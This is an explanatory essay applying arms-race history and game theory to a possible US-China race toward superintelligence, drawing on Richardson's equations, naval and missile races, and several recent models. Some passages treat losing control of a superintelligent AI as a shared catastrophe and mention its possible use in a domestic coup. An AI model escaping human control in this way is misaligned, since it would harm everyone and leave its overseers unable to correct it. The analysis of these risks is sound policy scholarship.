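| Outsiders can't tell attack from defence | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors, and striking first pays. Europe before 1914 came close | The dilemma is milder, and both sides can be fairly safe. Most of history |
| Outsiders can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression may pay. Peaceful states get a warning when a rival buys weapons for attack. Missile submarines, if they became easy to hunt | Doubly stable. Europe before 1914, if its leaders had understood their own weapons |

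Europe before 1914 appears twice because its leaders acted on a mistaken belief about whether attack or defence had the advantage. Machine guns and trenches gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, but Prussia's quick victories under Bismarck had persuaded leaders that attack wins wars. Jervis wrote that if the generals had known the defence was stronger, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

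Most AI belongs in the top row. Ships and aircraft come in distinct military and civilian versions, as Vaynman and Volpe point out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, but AI often does not. AI is also hard to count, because the owner of a trained model can copy it in minutes and run as many copies as the available chips allow.

States can also repurpose an AI model quickly. Turning a cargo ship into a warship takes months in a dockyard that anyone can photograph, but an operator can switch some AI systems from looking for weaknesses at home to looking for them abroad by typing new instructions. So even if a rival uses its AI only for defence today, other states get little of the warning that makes the lower row of the table safer.

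When offensive and defensive weapons look alike but defence is stronger, a state's arms spending is still a useful clue to its intentions. Jervis thought the level of spending gave important evidence, though he warned that a frightened state may spend as heavily as an aggressive one. Spending is a less useful clue for AI, because private companies do much of it and hope to sell to ordinary customers. A government can't tell from how much its rival's companies spend on data centres whether they are part of an arms programme.

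Whether AI favours attack or defence depends on how it is used, and a few measures belong in the safest case. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller observes that most steps to protect a country's AI industry from attack give that country little power to attack others. Examples include backup facilities and better ways of tracing a cyberattack to its source, though resilience can be expensive for the companies that have to provide it.

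Some scholars doubt that these two variables explain much. "Offensive realists" such as John Mearsheimer think that states compete for power because they can never be sure of each other's intentions. These realists object that most weapons can be used for both attack and defence, and that leaders of the same era disagree about which side has the advantage. The political scientist Charles Glaser replies by comparing a situation in which both sides have a weapon with one in which neither does. If conquest is harder when both have it, the weapon favours defence, even though an attacker could use it too. By this test, AI that finds software flaws would favour defence if two countries had fewer holes in their networks when both had the AI than when neither did.

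### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, described an arms race with two equations. If $x$ is the quantity of arms held by country A and $y$ the quantity held by country B, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

The left side of the first equation is the speed at which A's arms grow. The term $ky$ is A's reaction to B. If $k$ is 0.5, every unit that B holds pushes A to add half a unit a year. The term $-ax$ is fatigue, because arms cost money and the more A has, the harder it is to keep adding. The last term, $g$, is grievance, meaning anything that would make A arm even if B had nothing, such as ambition or a lost province. In the second equation, $l$, $b$ and $h$ play the same roles for B. The dollar test above is one way to think about $k$ and $l$, because states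 have to react more strongly when attack is cheaper than defence.

The race settles when both speeds are zero. Solving the two equations gives

$$x = \frac{bg + kh}{ab - kl} \qquad\qquad y = \frac{ah + lg}{ab - kl}$$

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are 1, $g$ and $h$ are 10, and both states start with no units. The table shows how many units each state has each year.

| $k$ and $l$ | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 20 | Final level |
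|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 34 | 88 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 21 | 46 | 573 | None |

At 1.1 the formula gives −100, which is not a possible quantity of arms, and the actual quantity grows without limit. But in the first two years, the race that will settle at 100 looks almost the same as the one that never will, so a government in the middle of a race would find it hard to tell which kind it was in.

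Small changes in fear can matter as much as large changes in grievance. With $k$ and $l$ at 0.9, halving both sides' grievances cuts the final level from 100 to 50. Reducing $k$ and $l$ to 0.8 instead has the same effect.

The race has a stable level only if $ab$ is greater than $kl$, so one state's weak reaction can offset another's strong one. If A adds two units for each of B's but B adds only 0.4 for each of A's, $kl$ is 0.8, and the race settles with A at 150 and B at 70. Adding a third country can remove the stable level. Two states that each add 0.6 units for each of the other's settle at 25 each. If a third joins and every state reacts at that rate to both of the others, each state's total reaction is 1.2 and the race has no stable level, even though any two of the states would be stable alone.

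Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took its exponential growth as support. But Smith (2020) explains in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, or because both countries are reacting to a third. He concludes that there is little statistical evidence for stable equations of this kind. Military spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit the equations from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

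The model also leaves out budget limits, except through the fatigue term, and any decision to start a war. Its leaders don't look ahead or negotiate. Richardson knew this, and called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations also assume that each state knows what the other has and that one unit is as good as another, and both assumptions are harder to defend for AI.

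Another objection may matter more for AI. Smith recounts an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that the model breaks down when a technology brings increasing returns, where each addition is worth more than the one before. If AI speeds up research on better AI, a state that already has a lot of it may find the next step easier. That would greatly weaken fatigue, the only thing in the model that slows any state down.

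### Battleships

The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is the classic case. A German navy law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and another in 1900 doubled the number to 38. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the fleet, wanted it to be strong enough that Britain would not dare to fight it. But Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis considered this half correct, since the Germans did build their navy against Britain, but he noted that the British often overlooked that their own fleet already held German trade and colonies hostage.

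In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so fast and heavily armed that it made older battleships nearly obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany could now compete on more even terms. In 1909 the Admiralty warned that Germany might have 17, and possibly 21, of the new ships by spring 1912. The Admiralty wanted six more for Britain and ministers who hoped to save money offered four, but after a public outcry the government ordered eight. By the end of March 1912, Germany had nine dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service, and Britain had 15.

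So Britain built more ships because it feared a German acceleration that never came. But the race did not escalate without limit, as in Richardson's unstable case. In his terms, Britain had a very high $k$. Winston Churchill, then head of the Admiralty, promised in 1912 to build two ships for every one that Germany added. Germany had high fatigue because it was also paying for Europe's strongest army, and from 1912 it gave the army priority. When war came in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers and Germany had 17.

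Before the First World War, the naval race helped make enemies of Britain and Germany, which were in many respects natural allies. Germany ended up with a large fleet and one more great power against it. But the fleets did not start the war. The armies expected to gain by moving first, while Jervis notes that submarines, mines and coastal forts led each navy to prepare to defend itself.

### The missile gap

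In the late 1950s the United States raced to match missiles that the Soviet Union had not built. The Soviets launched the first satellite in October 1957, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign.

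American satellites began to photograph Soviet territory in August 1960. By September 1961 the official estimate of Soviet launchers had fallen to between 10 and 25, and the true number seems to have been about four. The United States ended that year with around sixty intercontinental missiles, so the gap was in America's favour.

This discovery did not stop the build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted that year that his country would not have needed so large a nuclear arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead had helped to put the United States ahead, and this led the Soviet Union to build more missiles too. It put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up the difference, and by 1972 it had overtaken the United States, with about 1,500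 intercontinental missiles.

Khrushchev was partly to blame because he had encouraged the Americans to believe in the missile gap. Satellite photographs could correct the mistake because missile launchers are large and stay in one place. But photographs of a data centre don't show what the computers inside are doing.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Two famous examples can't show what usually happens. Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he suspected they had missed some races. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, asked whether a serious dispute between two major powers is more likely to become a war if both have been arming quickly. He fitted a curve to each power's military spending to measure how fast it was changing, and found a very large effect. When Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer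 Look*, tried to reproduce the result, he found almost no effect.

Susan Sample then tried to settle the matter in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997). The last row of the table comes from one of her tests, which used Diehl's measure of arms races.

| Study | Disputes with an arms race that became wars | Disputes without one that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
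| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

The world wars explain much of the disagreement. Wallace split them into pairs of countries and counted each pair as a separate war, so one conflict supplied many of his cases. His measure could also count a build-up by one side as an arms race. Diehl's sample had only 13 arms races, so one more war would have raised the first percentage from 23 to 31.

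Sample tested several competing measures of arms races on competing lists of disputes. Every combination showed a positive and statistically significant link between arming and war, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. Her result is the most convincing of the three, but it shows a much weaker link than Wallace's, since 39 of the 53 disputes with an arms race did not become wars.

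The danger also depends on who is racing and what they are disputing. Sample's later study, *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, covered disputes of all kinds and found that when both sides armed, escalation became more likely between two major powers and between two minor states, but not between a major power and a minor one. Disputes over territory were much more likely to escalate than others in nearly all circumstances. A race between two great powers would therefore be more worrying if they also disagreed about who owns an island.

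None of this proves that arms races cause wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be direct if new weapons made a rival so afraid that it attacked. It would be indirect if a race strengthened hardliners at home, who then refused a compromise that would have kept the peace. It would be spurious if a bitter rivalry produced both the weapons and the war. States may also arm because they already expect to fight.

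These studies are also biased in the other direction. Because they all begin with disputes, they leave out cases where a build-up deterred a rival from starting one. They also all measure arms races mostly by military spending, which would miss a good deal of competition in AI.

### Fear or ambition?

Most of the argument so far assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe, which political scientists call the spiral view. If it is right, threats make a frightened rival more dangerous, and reassurance works better. On the deterrence view, the rival wants more than safety and holds back only when it expects to lose. Weakness then invites aggression, and a concession encourages the rival to demand another.

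Applying the wrong view can be disastrous. British leaders in the 1930s thought more skilful diplomacy could have prevented the First World War, and this made them readier to believe that Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate. Jervis wrote that their policy would have suited a Germany that was content with the existing order, but that against the real one it "helped destroy Europe". The opposite mistake, treating a frightened state like Hitler's Germany, can create an enemy where there wasn't one.

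Both views predict that a rival will build more when you do, so it is hard to tell which one fits. The rival's response when you stop is better evidence. The United States stopped adding intercontinental missiles in 1967, and the Soviet Union kept going until it had many more. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, complained that the Soviets kept building whether America built or cut. This seems to support the deterrence view, but the Soviets had started far behind and had been humiliated over Cuba, and the United States had not really stopped competing, since from 1970 it put several warheads on many of its missiles.

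The timing of a build-up can also help show whether it was a reaction. Germany's navy laws fixed its shipbuilding for years ahead, so much of the fleet can't have been a reaction to what Britain built later. In Richardson's terms, the German build-up was mostly $h$, not $lx$. Britain's decision to order eight ships in 1909 was plainly a reaction. Germany may therefore have raced out of ambition and Britain out of fear.

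A state that only wants safety should choose defensive equipment when it can, and should pass up easy chances to seize something from a weaker neighbour. Private records also help reveal motives, since leaders tend to be franker with each other than in public, but historians usually get to read them decades too late. Even then, the records may show that a state wanted both safety and expansion. Jervis argued that before 1914 German leaders saw war as the best way both to expand and to avoid losing what they had.

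These tests are harder to run on AI. A country that releases fewer powerful models for a year may be showing restraint, running short of chips, or keeping its best work secret. Mueller adds, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that reputations change slowly and that foreign observers tend to notice whatever fits their suspicions, so one pause is unlikely to persuade a rival that has already made up its mind. While a rival's motives are uncertain, purely defensive steps have an advantage because they protect against an ambitious rival without alarming a frightened one.

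### Who depends on the rivalry?

A race also creates jobs, budgets and careers that depend on its continuing. Before the British naval scare of 1909, H. H. Mulliner, the managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works, repeatedly warned the government that the German arms maker Krupp was expanding its factories. Krupp had in fact expanded, but Mulliner's company made naval guns and wanted orders, so he had more reason than most to raise the alarm. In Germany, industrialists supported the Navy League, which campaigned for a bigger fleet.

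Agencies have similar interests. During the missile gap, the US Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles. The army and navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower estimates. All three were working from poor evidence, so each could easily believe the estimate that favored its own budget.

Jervis thought that pressure from a military-industrial complex, the network of armed services and suppliers that gain from military spending, makes it especially hard for peaceful states to cooperate. Richardson's equations suggest how much this could matter. Suppose that $k$ and $l$ are 0.9, so that the race would settle at 100, and that lobbying makes both countries a little less reluctant to spend but no more afraid of each other. If $a$ and $b$ fall from 1 to 0.95, the final level doubles to 200. If they fall to 0.9, there is no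 final level.

The AI industry's claims can also feed this fear. Mueller writes that companies and individuals have strong incentives to exaggerate what AGI will do, because this attracts investment, and that the US government has a relatively small voice. If a company tells investors it will soon have a decisive military technology, its share price may rise, but a foreign general who reads the same claim may conclude that time is running out.

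However, AI companies need the rivalry less than Krupp or Mulliner did. Only a few governments could buy battleships, while a company that sells a chatbot to millions of people would survive if the rivalry ended. It may still use the threat of a foreign rival to argue for subsidies or looser rules.

Some scholars go further and think that domestic interests explain nearly everything. Smith cites Dieter Senghaas, who called the action-reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and thought that armament mostly follows each country's internal needs. If he were right, military spending should have changed little when the Soviet Union collapsed. But American defence spending fell by about a third in real terms between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, so the rival had clearly mattered. However, the cuts stopped at roughly the level of the mid-1970s, when the Soviet Union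 still existed.

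## Is racing each country's best choice?

W. G. Nicholson recommended his railway without considering what would happen if neither Britain nor Russia built one. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps prevent this mistake by scoring every combination of choices. Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to race, by developing AI faster and less cautiously, or to hold back. Each cell lists A's score first, and higher scores are better.

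| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A scores 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, so racing is its dominant choice. The same is true for B, so both race and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

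This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by betraying the other, but both would be better off if both stayed silent.

If both countries race, neither gains by changing its own choice alone, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium. If both hold back, either could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. A promise to hold back doesn't help much, because B gains 2 points by racing if it believes A's promise, but only 1 if it expects A to race.

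### Four games from the same numbers

The result depends on how a country ranks the four outcomes. Attaching the same four numbers to different outcomes gives three other games.

| Game | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both race |
| Trust game | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Both hold back, or both race |
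| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | One races and the other holds back |
| Deadlock | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Both race |

In the trust game, a country wants to make the same choice as its rival, so whether to hold back or race depends on how much it trusts the rival to hold back. With these scores, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will hold back.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. The worst outcome is that neither does. A country that expected a mutual race to end in war would give way to a rival that had clearly committed to racing. But each country then has a reason to commit first, and both may do so before either notices that the other has.

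In deadlock, each country prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint, perhaps because it expects the race to bring cures and economic growth. The two governments then have no reason to negotiate restraint. Their race could still harm global welfare, because the scores leave out its effects on third countries.

### How the risk of disaster changes the game

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simple model to show how the same race can change from one type of game to another. If neither country builds superintelligence, both score 0. If one does, it has a chance $p$ of losing control of it, which would be a disaster for everyone. Otherwise, that country wins and the other loses. When both race, each has an even chance of building it first.

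Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing −4 and disaster −90. The scores then depend on $p$.

| $p$ | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0 | 0 | 2.1 | −4.9 | Deadlock |
| 5% | 5.0 | 0 | −1.7 | −8.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −10.0 | 0 | −15.6 | −21.2 | Trust game |

With these values, the prisoner's dilemma begins at about 3 percent and the trust game at 10 percent. In general, a country prefers mutual restraint to racing alone when

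$$p > \frac{W}{W+D}$$

where $W$ is the value of winning and $D$ the size of the disaster. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. If they are equally large it is 50 percent, and if the disaster is 99 times as large it is 1 percent.

The usual argument for racing is the harm from losing to a rival. That harm does not appear in this formula because a country cannot lose to a rival that is holding back. But it does affect how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. At a 20 percent risk of disaster, a country with the scores above would need to be at least 36 percent confident. If losing were scored −40 instead of −4, it would need to be at least 67 percent confident.

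The post's author calls a ratio of nine fairly conservative, since in a disaster humans would lose all control over the future and probably go extinct. The author also notes that Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. One reader replied that a leader might see winning as a chance to avoid dying of old age, in which case $W$ could also be very large. People who agree about how AI works may still disagree about which game it creates, because they value the outcomes differently.

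### When is it a prisoner's dilemma?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), works out when AGI would trap two countries in a race. It assumes that the countries are identical and that exactly one of them will develop AGI. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one with less effort spent on reducing risk.

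The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of $a$ and the other receives $b$. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to $x$. If either accelerates, both lose $c$, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't raises its chance of coming first by $0.5-x$. Multiplying this by the difference between the two rewards gives the benefit of accelerating, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

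$$(0.5-x)(a-b) > c$$

Suppose $a$ is 10, $b$ is 2 and $x$ is 0.3. The benefit is then 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. If $c$ is 1, a country scores 6.6 by accelerating alone and 6 if both keep to the baseline pace, so it accelerates. If $c$ is 3, a country scores only 4.6 by accelerating alone, and the race becomes a trust game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

According to the report, the United States and China will be trapped in a prisoner's dilemma if both believe the benefits of reaching AGI first outweigh the risks. If both believe the opposite, mutual restraint can be stable, although each still needs to know what the other is doing. Despite its title, the report therefore does not conclude that the AGI race must be a prisoner's dilemma.

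In the model, restraint means developing AGI at a baseline pace, so the result does not show whether countries would agree to stop. The model also assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards. If instead one government believed $c$ was 3 and the other believed it was 1, the first would want an agreement and the second would want to break it.

The model's treatment of risk is more questionable. Both countries incur the whole of $c$ as soon as one accelerates, even if the slower country develops AGI first, and they incur no more if both accelerate. Holding back once a rival has accelerated therefore does nothing to reduce the danger, which is why a country in the model always does better to accelerate too, however large $c$ is.

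Suppose instead that the penalty is 1 if one country accelerates and 3 if both do. A country whose rival accelerates then scores 3.4 by holding back and 3 by accelerating too, so the game becomes chicken. "AI for National Security and Global Welfare" calls chicken generally unrealistic for AGI, but acknowledges that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

### The case for a trust game

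Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that countries that have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't." On this view, the United States must win because it could not safely come second. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this premise for the sake of argument and use it to argue against racing. They also assume that states understand what superintelligence could do and care above all about their own survival.

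If superintelligence could defeat any army, they argue, a rival would have reason to stop a country's project before it succeeded. The rival might attack data centres, perhaps using only cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of avoiding nuclear war. The country could try to prevent this by keeping its project secret, but the energy use, chips and buildings would be hard to hide. If spies could steal the research, the rival might feel less need to attack, but the country would lose its lead.

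Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability, because rivals could catch up if progress were gradual. Such a jump would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the winner did control it, the few people in charge could use it against their own country, for example in a coup, so the United States might destroy its democracy while trying to protect it.

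If these dangers are large enough, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, and the race is a trust game. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their printed table, read in the usual way, swaps the 2 and the 0, and with those scores it would not be a trust game.) With the scores given here, a country should hold back if it is more than 11 percent confident that its rival will. This is why they think a treaty could work even if inspectors sometimes missed violations.

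Another example in the paper leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead if the United States stops, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. The United States would then build the system, because stopping would be worthwhile only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would stop too. Whether weak verification is enough therefore depends on the scores, and it may not be enough even when both countries prefer restraint.

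Each premise is also open to challenge. If James Fearon is right that AGI would not provide a reliable way to destroy a nuclear arsenal, a rival would have less reason to attack a country developing it, but that country would also have less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who expect a decisive advantage, and they say it applies less to AI that improves gradually.

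An ambitious state might accept some risk to its survival for the chance to dominate others. Leaders' interests may also differ from their countries'. A great concentration of power at home would harm citizens, but the leader who gained that power might see it as a benefit. And concern for liberal democracy would not stop an authoritarian government from racing.

### When one country is ahead

The games so far treat the two countries as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues allow one to be ahead. They wanted to test the common claim that a moratorium on superintelligence goes against a state's self-interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a prohibition, but anyone can check the paper's formulas.

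The model has five quantities.

- The winner's advantage $W$ runs from 0, where coming second is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control $C$ measures disaster against the value of a safe win. At $C=2$, a disaster is twice as bad as winning is good.
- The capability gap $\Delta$ is the frontrunner's lead, with 0 meaning that the countries are level.
- Uncertainty $\sigma$ is small when the more capable country is almost sure to win, and larger when the result is less predictable.
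- Safety $s$ is the chance that the winner keeps control of its AI. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster.

The 15 percent risk is based on surveys of AI researchers, and a country that races accepts it in exchange for speed. In the formulas, racing while a rival pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to the country's capability. A country that is 0.1 behind a pausing rival can therefore end up 0.05 ahead by racing.

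Depending on these quantities, the model produces one of four scenarios. Both countries pause in "Safe Harmony", and both race in "Preemption". "Trust" is the trust game, where it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses because it fears disaster and can probably win anyway, while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

Two thresholds determine which outcome applies. A country whose rival pauses will pause too if

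$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)q-1$$

A country whose rival races will still pause if

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{(1-s)/\sigma}-1\right)q-1$$

Here $q$ is the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. For the laggard, whose rival is ahead, $q$ is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma})$. For the frontrunner, it is 1 minus that amount.

I calculated the numbers below from these formulas; they do not appear in the paper. With $s=0.85$, $W=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the thresholds are $5.18q-1$ and $19.73q-1$. If the countries are level, $q$ is 0.5 and the thresholds are about 1.59 and 8.86. When $C$ is below 1.59, only racing is stable. Between 1.59 and 8.86, both countries may pause or both may race. Above 8.86, each country does better by pausing whatever the other does.

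Now set $C$ at 2 and let one country pull ahead.

| Frontrunner's lead ($\Delta$) | Laggard pauses with a pausing rival if $C$ is at least | Frontrunner pauses against a racing rival if $C$ is at least | Result at $C=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 | Both pause, or both race |
| 0.1 | 2.79 | 4.31 | Both race |
| 0.2 | 3.56 | 1.35 | Laggard races, frontrunner pauses |

The pause that was stable between equals fails when one country leads by 0.1. If both pause, the laggard has a 27 percent chance of winning. Racing alone raises that chance to 62 percent, which is worth the risk of disaster when $C$ is only 2. The frontrunner would rather pause if the laggard did, but once the laggard races, it does better by racing too.

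| With a lead of 0.1 and $C=2$ | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.19, 0.34 |
| Frontrunner races | 0.51, −0.20 | 0.32, −0.07 |

The frontrunner has the preferences of a trust game, so it would pause if it trusted the laggard to pause too. The laggard has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, so it does better by racing whatever the frontrunner does. Trust is therefore not enough to prevent a race, and both countries end up worse off than if they had paused. If the laggard knew that the frontrunner would detect a race in time to respond, it might prefer to pause and keep its score of 0.27, but the countries in this model choose only once and at the same time.

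A more capable rival can make an agreement easier or harder to keep. At a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner is safe enough to pause even if the laggard races, but the laggard needs a higher $C$ before it will pause, because it expects to lose if both countries are careful.

In the model, if the countries are level and $C$ is 2, each will pause only if it is at least about 79 percent confident that the other will too. At $C=5$, 20 percent is enough. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that a worse disaster makes imperfect verification more acceptable, but the requirement at $C=2$ is still demanding.

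Other assumptions move the thresholds too. The table below keeps the countries level and the racing risk at 15 percent.

| | Only racing is stable below | Only pausing is stable above |
|---|---|---|
| $W=1$, $\sigma=0.1$ | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| $W=0.7$, $\sigma=0.1$ | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| $W=1$, $\sigma=0.2$ | 0.76 | 2.16 |

Restraint is easier if the winner's advantage is smaller, so it matters a great deal whether a lead in AI would last. It is also easier if the result is harder to predict, because extra speed then does less to secure a win. Roussel and colleagues describe $\sigma$ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But somebody always wins in their formulas, so $\sigma$ mostly measures how much luck affects who wins.

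The model's "pause" differs from a real ban because when both countries pause, one of them still develops superintelligence, without any risk. Under a real ban, a laggard would not have to expect defeat, so it might be more willing to join than the formulas suggest. A frontrunner might be less willing, because it would give up a prize it expected to win safely.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of $C$ are rising. They cite opinion polls, letters from researchers, Britain's 2023 safety summit and the safety institutes that several countries then created. This evidence shows that more people took the danger seriously, but not that any government thinks disaster would be twice as bad as victory would be good. The paper also cites President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025.

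### Why a bigger disaster might not deter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026, first posted December 2025) argues that the risk of a larger disaster may not make a country more careful if the disaster would hit everyone. In his model, a country that is about to deploy AGI decides whether to go first or let its rival do so.

Let $\pi$ be the chance that the AI is safe, $V$ its value, $D$ the cost of a disaster and $I$ the price of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the two countries receive

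$$\text{Leader} = \pi V-(1-\pi)D-I \qquad\qquad \text{Follower} = -(1-\pi)D$$

The expected loss from disaster, $(1-\pi)D$, is the same in both payoffs. It therefore cancels when a country subtracts one payoff from the other to decide whether to lead, leaving $\pi V-I$. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose the AI is worth 20, has an 80 percent chance of being safe and costs 8 to deploy. A disaster would do 100 units of harm to each country. The leader then expects to lose 12 and the follower 20. A country that deploys the AI expects a loss, but it expects to lose 8 more if its rival deploys it instead. If a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, the leader expects to lose 192 and the follower 200, so the difference is still 8.

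In this example, a country goes first whenever the AI is worth more than 10. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the AI is worth more than 35 when a disaster would cause a loss of 100, or more than 260 when the loss would be 1,000. Tan calls the range between 10 and the higher threshold the "suicide region". A larger disaster widens this region because it raises the upper threshold but not the lower one.

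He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch a nuclear attack can expect to avoid the retaliation an attack would provoke, so the more destructive a nuclear war would be, the more reason a country has to wait rather than attack. Waiting offers no such protection from another country's uncontrolled AI.

A country may have even more reason to race if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and the rival's only 70 percent. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, going first seems to prevent an expected loss of 10. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the country would deploy its AI even if it expected no other benefit. Both countries may reason this way, although they can't both be right about whose AI is safer.

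The algebra is sound, but the cancellation depends on the rival deploying its AI anyway, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. Tan assumes that the race is already under way, and says this is why his result differs from that of Abraham and colleagues, whose countries choose before it begins. Their model contains a similar cancellation. Once one country accelerates, both lose $c$, so $c$ no longer affects the other's choice. Restraint can still make sense in their model because they also consider the case in which neither country accelerates.

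Waiting could greatly reduce the risk, because AI becomes safer in Tan's formula as research continues. If the formula implied a 63 percent chance of safety after five years, it would imply 86 percent after ten. If a disaster meant a loss of 1,000 for each country, waiting together for the extra five years would cut each country's expected loss from 368 to 135. But a country that only compares leading with following at the same moment leaves out this benefit.

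In the model by Roussel and colleagues, pausing against a racing rival slightly lowers the risk of disaster, because the pausing country sometimes wins and its AI is then safe. If the countries are level, the chance of disaster is 15 percent when both race and about 12.3 percent when one pauses. Because this reduction is small, $C$ must reach 8.86 before a country would pause against a racing rival. Without any reduction, even a very large disaster would not deter it from racing.

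Tan also claims that a smaller disaster, or "warning shot", would not stop the race. His formulas give a reason to doubt this. The size of a disaster cancels out, but the chance that AI is safe still matters because a country can only profit from AI that works. If an accident convinced both countries that the chance of safety was 20 percent instead of 80, the value at which they would deploy would rise from 10 to 40. An accident could therefore delay them if it raised their estimate of the risk, but not if it raised only their estimate of the damage.

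In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Philip Root (2026) also finds some room for restraint. He builds a series of game models, finally adding risks that accumulate, such as misuse and the spread of the technology. He concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### What the models leave out

All these calculations include only two players. If the United States and China both held back, another country or a private company might still go ahead, and each government would have to consider that before agreeing to pause. Roussel and colleagues expect that with more players, a pause would be rational in fewer situations. They also assume that the race ends with the first superintelligence, although the loser might still build its own and create another chance of disaster.

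In the simplest models, the countries also choose only once. Real governments can watch each other and change course, which can make restraint easier if they detect cheating in time. They also have more than two choices. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whatever the pace of progress. If this made coming second less dangerous, it would weaken the case for racing.

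Actors within a state can also have different interests. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies, but a firm may race for profit when its government would prefer caution. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American party in power is also playing an electoral game, so a president may race even when the country as a whole is in a trust game.

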